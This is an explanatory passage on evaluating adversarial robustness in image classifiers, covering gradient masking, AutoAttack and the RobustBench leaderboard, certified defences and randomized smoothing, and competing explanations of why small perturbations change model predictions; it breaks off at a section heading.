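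Attack results can suggest that a model is masking its gradients. A white-box attack has all the information a black-box attack has and more, so it should succeed at least as often. If random search, or an attack that sees only the model's output, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack probably failed because of masking. It is equally suspicious if a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack or if a larger budget lowers the success rate. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and a higher score means that the test is broken.

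### Broken defences and the rules that followed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR conference that year, whose designers claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the other two were forms of adversarial training. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them.

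After that, it became normal for designers to try adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences that had appeared at leading conferences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They picked these defences because they were instructive, so the result doesn't measure what share of all defences would fail. Still, peer review and the designers' sincere attempts at self-criticism had not been enough to catch the errors in these thirteen.

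Carlini and colleagues drew up their evaluation rules in 2019, between these two studies. Under these rules, a paper should state a precise threat model and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do. The designers should then try as hard as they can to break their own defence, attacking the whole system from input to answer with several substantially different methods. They should report clean accuracy, run the checks for masking, and publish their code and trained model. The rules also apply to attackers. If the designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

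Satisfying the checklist doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. The team that wrote it warns that a useless defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not satisfy them all. The team also raises a problem with incentives, estimating that only one paper re-evaluates existing defences for every ten that propose new ones. As a result, most published scores have been tested only by the defences' own designers.

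### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the dependence on the designers' own choices. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- The first is a version of projected gradient descent that picks its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when the loss stops improving it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
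- The second uses the same search with a different loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero. The second loss is a ratio of differences between class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a thousand leaves it unchanged, and a model can't mask its gradient just by being overconfident.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it, staying close to the original image.
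- Square uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the scores move in the attacker's favour.

The attacks fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them. For example, Square still works when the gradients are useless, while the gradient attacks are far more efficient when the gradients are sound. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than fifty published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

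*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small example of how robust accuracy is measured. It uses 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which an adversarially trained model classified correctly. A basic projected gradient attack left 29 of the 50 correct, or 58%. AutoAttack's first attack, run on the 46, fooled the model on 19 and left 27. Its second attack, run only on those 27, fooled the model on one more, which lowered accuracy to 26 of 50, or 52%. The gap between the two methods is usually smaller for strong models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), lists four robust ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy on 1,000 images is 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step projected gradient descent.

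Because AutoAttack always uses the same four attacks, someone could design a model that defeats only those. AutoAttack's figure is therefore still an upper bound on worst-case robustness, although usually a much tighter one.

### The best scores on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences under AutoAttack. A defence qualifies only if its gradients are generally not zero, its answers involve no randomness, and it does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. According to RobustBench, defences that don't meet these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The restriction is sensible, but it means the leaderboard mostly covers adversarial training and its variants.

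The table shows the best entry by the end of each year, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The first row and the 2020 CIFAR-10 result appear in an early copy of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The other results appear in the list that Croce and colleagues keep with their code.

| By the end of | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
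|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | – | – |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The 2018 entry, Mądry and colleagues' model, scores 44.04%, slightly below the 46% they reported from their own attacks. CIFAR-10 scores rose by 22 points in the next two years and by only 8 in the four after that. The current leader's paper predicts that scores will level off near 90%. A standard model on the same list scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under attack. The early copy also includes four published defences with clean accuracies of about 89% to 94% and robust accuracies below 2%.

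*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models that use a method called MeanSparse as the most robust on both datasets, with robust accuracies of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard lists the same two models at 73.10% and 58.92%, which puts them second and third. The scores probably differ because Bunzel uses the AutoAttack results, whereas the leaderboard's maintainers prefer the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated, including with adaptive attacks. If so, AutoAttack overestimated the models' robust accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, enough to change which model ranks first on each.

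The leaderboard is probably no longer being updated. When Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, checked at the end of August 2025, the last change to the leaderboard's code was from 31 March. In mid-2026, Bunzel found that the newest model listed dated from 2024. Researchers still use the rankings, but they could well be missing a better model from 2025 or 2026.

### Certification

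A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given image, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. Its true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy measured under attack.

The simplest proof uses the margin, which is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. Suppose we know a number $K$ such that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes each score by at most $Kr$. Mathematicians call $K$ a Lipschitz constant. In the worst case, the perturbation lowers the top score by $Kr$ and raises the runner-up by $Kr$, which narrows the margin $m$ by $2Kr$. The answer therefore can't change as long as

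$$r<\frac{m}{2K}.$$

With a margin of 0.6 and a constant of 2, the model's answer is safe from every change shorter than 0.15.

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can calculate the distance to the boundary exactly. If the classifier decides by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, Göpfert and colleagues give the L2 distance as $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$ and the L∞ distance as $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_1$. When $w$ is (3, 4) and $w\cdot x+b$ is 1, these distances are 1/5 and 1/7. A deep network has no such formula. We can get a valid $K$, a bound on how much the network can stretch a perturbation, by multiplying the constants of its layers, but this assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can. For an ordinary network, the resulting $K$ is so large that the certificate covers only tiny perturbations. Designers who want useful certificates therefore train networks to keep the constants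 small, an approach that Mangal and colleagues consider the most promising.

Other methods compute bounds on the network's scores over the whole ball. For an L∞ budget, each input number lies in an interval, and from these intervals a program can compute an interval for every activation and finally for every score. If the lower end of the correct class's interval is above the upper end of every other class's interval, the model is proven robust at that image. The intervals are wider than necessary, so the proof can fail even when the model is robust at that image. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it never certifies an image at which the model is not robust, and complete if it can also produce an adversarial example whenever it does not certify an image. Complete certification is NP-complete for deep networks, so in practice the computing time can grow very rapidly with the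 size of the network.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for large networks without examining their insides. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, as follows. Add random Gaussian noise to the image many times, ask $f$ to label each noisy copy, and let $g$ output the most frequent label. The noise has standard deviation σ in every number of the image. If $f$ outputs the top class with probability at least $p_A$, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ keeps its answer under every L2 perturbation shorter than

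$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. The class probabilities add up to 1, so $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, and substituting that value simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

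This comes from the least favourable $f$, which outputs the top class on one side of a flat boundary and another class on the other side. The attacker pushes the image straight towards that boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the top-class side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the image, a distance of 0.64. When the image has moved that far, half of the copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same probabilities can be worse.

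Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from its samples. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty. Estimating $p_A$ from samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower limit at that confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 when the noise is 0.5. Sampling is also slow, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test such methods on 1% of ImageNet's validation images. The network must also cope with heavy noise. On an ImageNet image, noise of 0.5 has a typical L2 length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64.

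Certified scores have improved considerably. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius by using a ready-made image-generation model to remove most of the noise before classification. L∞ certificates are much harder to get. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues certified about 35% in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), less than half of the leaderboard's best score for the same budget. The gap exists partly because the proofs are weak and partly because models that are easy to certify are less accurate to begin with.

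The 71% for certified ImageNet models can't be compared directly with the 59.68% at the top of RobustBench because the two figures use different limits on perturbations. The 4/255 L∞ box on ImageNet contains perturbations with an L2 length of up to 6.1, twelve times the certified radius of 0.5. That radius guarantees robustness to L∞ changes of only about a third of one 8-bit step.

Each certificate applies to one input, one norm and one perturbation budget. As Carlini and colleagues point out, proofs for a set of test images don't cover any other image, although the share of test images that can be certified is a fair estimate of the share for new images of the same kind. A deployed system can run the certifier on each new input and decline to answer when the proof fails. Even then, the certificate guarantees only that perturbations within the budget won't change the answer, which may still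 be wrong.

### Robustness curves

A single robust accuracy describes a model at one budget, and two models can swap ranks at a different budget. Göpfert and colleagues recommend plotting error against budget, which shows where the ranking changes. They call this plot a robustness curve. One of their examples, taken from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, compares two linear classifiers on a two-class problem. One input feature is reliable but imperfect: it is +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability $p$. The many remaining features are each very noisy, with a mean that leans only slightly, by η, towards the correct class. One classifier uses only the reliable feature, and the other averages all the noisy ones.

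For example, let $p$ be 0.9 and suppose there are 900 noisy features, each with a lean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of 30, so the average is right almost every time. However, an L∞ attacker can shift every feature by the full budget $\varepsilon$, which moves the average by $\varepsilon$ too. The averaging classifier's robust accuracy is therefore $\Phi(30\,(0.1-\varepsilon))$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, but the reliable feature keeps its sign under any change smaller than 1.

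| L∞ budget | Averages the noisy features | Uses the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 90% |

The averaging classifier would rank first in a paper that reported only the 0.05 budget and far behind in one that reported only 0.1. Both rankings would be correct, but a reader who saw just one couldn't tell that the order depends on the budget. Leaderboards that use a single customary budget, such as 8/255, have the same limitation.

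For deep networks, testers have to estimate the curve with attacks, so the measured curve shows fewer errors than the true one. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, like FAB, gives the whole curve in one run, because sorting the images by the size of that perturbation shows how many the model misclassifies at each budget. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. If the curve levels off before then, the attack is failing for some reason other than robustness, since an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace any image with one from another class.

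## Why small perturbations change a model's answer

Robust accuracy shows how often a model fails within a perturbation budget, but not why. A good explanation has to account for why a chosen perturbation does far more damage than a random one of the same size, and why perturbations often transfer between separately trained networks. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each implies something different about a model that fails the test.

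### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations change a deep network's answer because the network is too linear. Earlier researchers had speculated that the cause was extreme nonlinearity. In a linear classifier with score $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the fast gradient sign method changes each input $x_i$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, so the score rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If all $d$ weights have the same size $m$, the rise is $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with the number of inputs.

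Now move each number up or down by ε at random. Most of the pushes cancel. The total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon m\sqrt{d}$, so the worst perturbation moves the score

$$\frac{\varepsilon m d}{\varepsilon m \sqrt{d}}=\sqrt{d}$$

times as far as a typical random one. That is 28 times on MNIST, 55 times on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on ImageNet, although the two perturbations have the same L∞ size and the same L2 length. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the worst perturbation moves the score by about $96m$, as much as switching 96 numbers from one end of their range to the other. A typical random one moves it by $1.7m$. With unequal weights the ratio is smaller under L∞, but for an L2 budget it is √d whatever the weights are.

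Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to small perturbations, which is the simplest evidence that linearity can cause the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and their attack, with a budget of 0.25, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They point out that designers also choose nearly linear components for deep networks because these are easier to train. When they changed an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction, the network's scores changed piecewise linearly, and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range of budgets.

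Errors that fill such broad regions would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation only has to point roughly in a direction that raises the loss, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified the same adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

However, the sum leaves out that the gap between the classes' scores can also grow with $d$. The last section's classifier, which averaged 900 noisy features, would still drop to 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 if it averaged nine million. The number of inputs therefore can't explain the failure by itself. The classifier must also rely on differences between the classes that are small in each input. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also argue that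 linearity isn't enough to explain adversarial examples. They attribute them to decision boundaries that tilt close to the data along directions where the images hardly vary.

If the linear account is right, a failed test shows that the model adds up weak evidence from thousands of pixels and nothing limits the total. It does not indicate overfitting, because a very simple classifier fails just as badly. For comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network whose units respond only to inputs near a learned template. It still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such networks generalise poorly, and the team could not train deeper versions well.

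### Errors in random noise

The same geometry lets us estimate how close the nearest error is from how often random noise fools a classifier. Randomized smoothing relies on the same relation. If a flat decision boundary lies at an L2 distance $D$ from an image, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the error rate μ is then $\Phi(-D/\sigma)$, however many numbers the image has, and therefore

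$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise typically has a length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier that withstands noise of length 39 in 99 cases out of 100 can therefore still make an error on a perturbation about 170 times smaller. Increasing the distance to the nearest error to 0.5 would require reducing the error rate in noise to about one in 3.5 million.

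The formula is exact only for flat boundaries. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested how well it fits real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further from the images than predicted.

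The prediction can be far off for a single image. When noise of 0.08 was added to copies of one panda photograph, the model labeled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25. A targeted attack found a poodle error at 0.19, but an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to error regions of any shape. Among regions that contain the same share of an image's noisy copies, a region consisting of everything on one side of a flat boundary is farthest from typical copies. So if any classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong in noise of 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. But the inequality doesn't limit how far the clean image itself is from an error. For example, Ford and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network resisted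 small perturbations much better than a standard one but did no better in noise.

On this account, an adversarial example is only the nearest point in a region of errors that random noise already reaches, so a model that fails an adversarial test is also inaccurate on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found some support for this, since defences that rely on masked gradients also failed to improve accuracy in noise. But noise doesn't represent every kind of image corruption. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast change, the standard network scored 85% and the adversarially trained one only 55%.

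Errors on noisy images are also difficult to remove. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of up to 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but 77.5% on test images at that noise level.

### Theorems about every classifier

Researchers have used isoperimetric inequalities in several theorems to argue that small adversarial perturbations are unavoidable. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied data points on the surfaces of high-dimensional spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies very close to any equator, and a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins only 0.042 above it. Of all the regions of that area where a classifier could be wrong, a cap is the furthest from the remaining points. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of the sphere therefore has an error within about 0.042 of at least half of all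 points, whereas two random points are typically 1.41 apart. In this setting, adversarial examples become rarer only if the classifier makes fewer ordinary errors.

According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), theorems of this kind assume that each class's data are concentrated like high-dimensional Gaussian data and that the classifier makes some errors on clean inputs. Real classifiers meet the second assumption, but nobody has shown that photographs meet the first. *Adversarial Spheres* calls its data "highly idealized" and notes that adversarial training has increased robustness on real images without lowering the ordinary error rate, so if such a limit exists for photographs, standard networks were far from it.

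Other theorems make different assumptions. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, describe a theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) for images that a generator produces from random numbers. Its bound depends on the generator, so it applies to photographs only to the extent that the generated images resemble them. Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derive limits from the number of dimensions of the image space. These limits weaken when a class's images occupy a tiny part of that space, as photographs of one kind of object probably do.

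Dai and Gifford's theorem counts every possible grid of pixel values equally, so it makes no assumption about how images are distributed. If a class contains at most half of all possible $n$-by-$n$ images with $h$ colour channels, then for every positive $c$, the fraction of its images that keep their label under every change to $2+c\sqrt{h}\,n$ pixel values is less than $2e^{-2c^2}$. At CIFAR-10 size, this means that an attacker who can change 92 of the 3,072 pixel values can change the label of more than 99% of the images in such a class.

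We can see why from a classifier that labels an image by whether it is brighter or darker than average. If we fill an image's 3,072 numbers at random, their sum is usually within 32 of the halfway point, 1,536. An attacker can nearly always push the sum past that point by turning about three dozen dark values bright. Dai and Gifford prove that this crude rule is, by their measure, close to the most robust classifier possible.

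But nearly all of these grids look like television static. Photographs are such a tiny share of the images the theorem counts that a classifier could keep the right label on every photograph and still satisfy it. The theorem is also weak at the perturbation sizes usually tested. For the same 1% of images, its best L2 bound at CIFAR-10 size is about 3.7, more than twice the L2 length of the largest perturbation allowed by an L∞ limit of 8/255. Its L∞ bound grows to the full range from black to white, so it rules out nothing.

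The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels whatever appears on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. The labelled images make up less than half of all grids, so a small number of changes can turn most of them into unlabelled ones. The perturbation in their illustration, a line drawing of a parachute, changes few pixels but is plainly visible and adds a meaning that anyone can see.

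The Gaussian theorem also covers human observers if we treat a person as a fixed rule for labelling images. Suppose someone mislabels one noisy copy in a million at a noise level of 0.1. At least half of the noisy copies would then lie within 0.48 of an image the person mislabels. An experiment with a few thousand trials couldn't rule out an error rate that low.

The newest result concerns untrained networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with random weights and two possible answers. It assumes a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not grow too much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the very common ReLU. Under these assumptions, a single gradient step changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%. For most inputs, the length of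 the step is on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input as a vector and $d$ is the number of values in it. For an image with brightness values around 0.5, that is about 0.5 times a constant that depends on the network's design.

The proof makes the linear account rigorous for these networks. The output is moderate in size, and its gradient at the input is not too small and barely changes nearby, so a small change to the input along the gradient must push the output past zero. A network can therefore be this sensitive before it has learned any pattern from data. However, the "most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, and training can change this sensitivity, as adversarial training does.

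The best models on RobustBench classify most images correctly under attack at the usual perturbation budgets, so most failures at these budgets are avoidable and the test can be used to distinguish between models. If theorems like these applied to photographs at those budgets, every model would fail, and a failed test would reveal nothing about a particular model.

### Predictive features that people do not use

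*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the perturbation carries real information about the wrong class, in patterns that people don't use. The explanations so far treat the perturbation as meaningless.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0$. It is robustly useful if it still does so when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

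$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally.

Relying on a measurement that makes a classifier more accurate can also make it vulnerable to small perturbations. For example, say one measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent measurement averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first alone classifies 84% of cases correctly, while the second alone is wrong about once in 3.5 million cases. For Gaussian data, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 500. A typical cat scores 1 + 25 = 26. Lowering the second measurement by 0.1 reduces the score to −24, which changes the classification to dog.

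To test whether real datasets contain such features, the team randomly picked a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to the new class, then relabeled it to match. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The team trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a reduced version of ImageNet.

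| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, the same new label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. In the second row, what people see in the images has almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. In the third row, the visible shapes are consistently paired with the wrong labels. If the photographs of dogs are all labelled "cat", for instance, a network that learns what dogs look like will call every dog in the test a cat. The networks still got 43.7% right, so they had learned a good deal from the perturbations.

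The team also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the set from a standard network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples made on one network can fool another. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also more vulnerable to examples made on the original network.

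Several replies limit the conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues report that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and that cannot be used to train a new network to classify, so some perturbations do not use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Goh showed that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment can come from robust features that leak into the perturbations. Such leakage cannot explain the third row, where robust features lower the score. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes, and the result for untrained networks supports this.

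Other researchers dispute what the features are. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the experiment cannot distinguish a faint property of cats from a quirk of how the pictures were gathered. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that these features fail a stricter test. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

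Under this explanation, a model that fails has learned something true about its dataset, and the failure shows that it uses patterns that people do not rely on. This is a weakness if an attacker can alter the input or if the patterns are missing from photographs from other sources. The failure is weaker evidence that the model has learned nothing about cats. It is a further assumption that people cannot use these patterns at all, and experiments on human observers can test it.

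### Categories that are too large

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They propose that small perturbations can change the network's answer because this set is so large that every photograph, whatever it shows, lies close to it.

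To sample the set, they start from an image of random static and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident that it shows, say, a cat. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how the results vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th independent direction, their main measure, the participation ratio, is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

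Three directions with equal variance give a dimension of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

| Images | Participation ratio on CIFAR-10 (maximum 3,072) |
|---|---|
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 |
| Photographs of one class | about 10 |

On ImageNet, the figures are more than 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. The figures for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, are similarly large, even when a string of random letters replaces the description.

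A simple model gives a reason why larger categories should be closer to a random point. Two random points in the space of CIFAR-10 images have an average squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512. If a category extends freely in $d$ of the 3,072 directions, only the others contribute to its distance from a random point, so the average squared distance is $(3072-d)/6$. In the team's more realistic version, where the category has a limited extent in each direction, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ grows. A squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7.1, which is still four times the longest perturbation allowed by the customary 8/255 budget, so the model does not predict failures at that budget.

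The team then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. In their plots, the more robust networks clearly tend to have lower dimensions and lie further from random images, although the text gives no correlation coefficient. Some samples from the most robust networks look like animals.

If this explanation is right, a failed test shows that the model's "cat" category includes an enormous number of images that nobody would call a cat. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2014. They fed random noise to an MNIST network, and it classified 98.35% of the noise images as some digit with more than 50% confidence. Its average confidence on those images was 92.8%.

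The correlation does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could produce both, and the team didn't test whether reducing the dimension in another way would increase robustness. The correlation is also imperfect. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had a dimension of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as the standard network's average.

Strictly speaking, each set of images about which a network is more than 90% confident has all 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust networks, because confidence stays above 90% under every sufficiently tiny change to the pixels. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on how the team obtained them. Static needs only a slight change to make a standard network confident, so the samples for that network are still mostly static, which spreads evenly in every direction. We should therefore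 expect a participation ratio close to 3,072 for these samples.

A bigger problem with the comparison with people is that the human figure of about 10 comes from photographs in the dataset, while the network's figure comes from images that a search built out of static. If we instead collected the dataset photographs that the network confidently classifies as cats, we would get nearly the same photographs and a dimension of about 10 again. People also accept many images as cats that no dataset contains, such as drawings, cats in impossible colours and cats half surrounded by static. In that last case alone, about 1,500 numbers can vary freely while the cat stays recognisable.

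Including such images would raise the human figure, though perhaps not by much, because the participation ratio mainly counts the directions with the most variance. People's categories are very plausibly still far smaller than a standard network's, since people do not confidently see cats in static. But the roughly 300-fold gap between 10 and 3,060 compares a collection of photographs with the results of a search. Measuring the human side in the same way would require starting from static, altering it until a viewer confidently saw a cat, and recording how much the resulting images varied.

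## When a small perturbation changes the right answer

Robust accuracy compares a model's answer on every image in the norm ball with the correct label of the image at the centre. If an altered image shows something else, a model that switches to the new correct answer counts as fooled, while one that repeats the old answer counts as robust.

### Two kinds of failure

To describe the problem, we need a source of correct labels that doesn't depend on the model. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this source the oracle. In practice it is usually a group of people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use an oracle $O$ that can also answer ⊥, meaning that an image fits none of the categories. Take a classifier $f$, an image $x$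 that it labels correctly, and an altered image $x^*$ within the budget. Then $x^*$ is a sensitivity failure if

$$f(x^*)\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad O(x^*)=O(x),$$

and an invariance failure if

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\quad O(x^*)\neq O(x)\quad\text{and}\quad O(x^*)\neq\bot.$$

The usual test assumes $O(x^*)=O(x)$, so it can't detect an invariance failure. The second definition also needs the budget, because without it any 3 that a model misclassifies as an 8 would count as an invariance failure for every 8 in the dataset.

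A classifier that gives the same answer to every image has no sensitivity failures at any budget, but its low clean accuracy reveals the problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that ignores part of its input and still has almost perfect clean accuracy. It has to say which of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on, but it ignores ten of the coordinates. This hardly matters for random points, because ten coordinates hold only about 2% of the squared length. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still answer "inner". An attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere and, while keeping it on that sphere, shift length into the ignored coordinates until the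 classifier answers "inner". A test for sensitivity failures finds only the second problem, so all the points on the inner sphere look safe.

Networks trained on photographs also ignore much of the information in an image. In the 2018 paper, Jacobsen's team built an ImageNet network that turns each image into an equally long list of numbers and can run in reverse. The first thousand numbers are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the answer. The team combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same thousand probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary network. These changes had no size limit, so they don't show that invariance failures exist close to a given photograph.

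### Why no single budget prevents both

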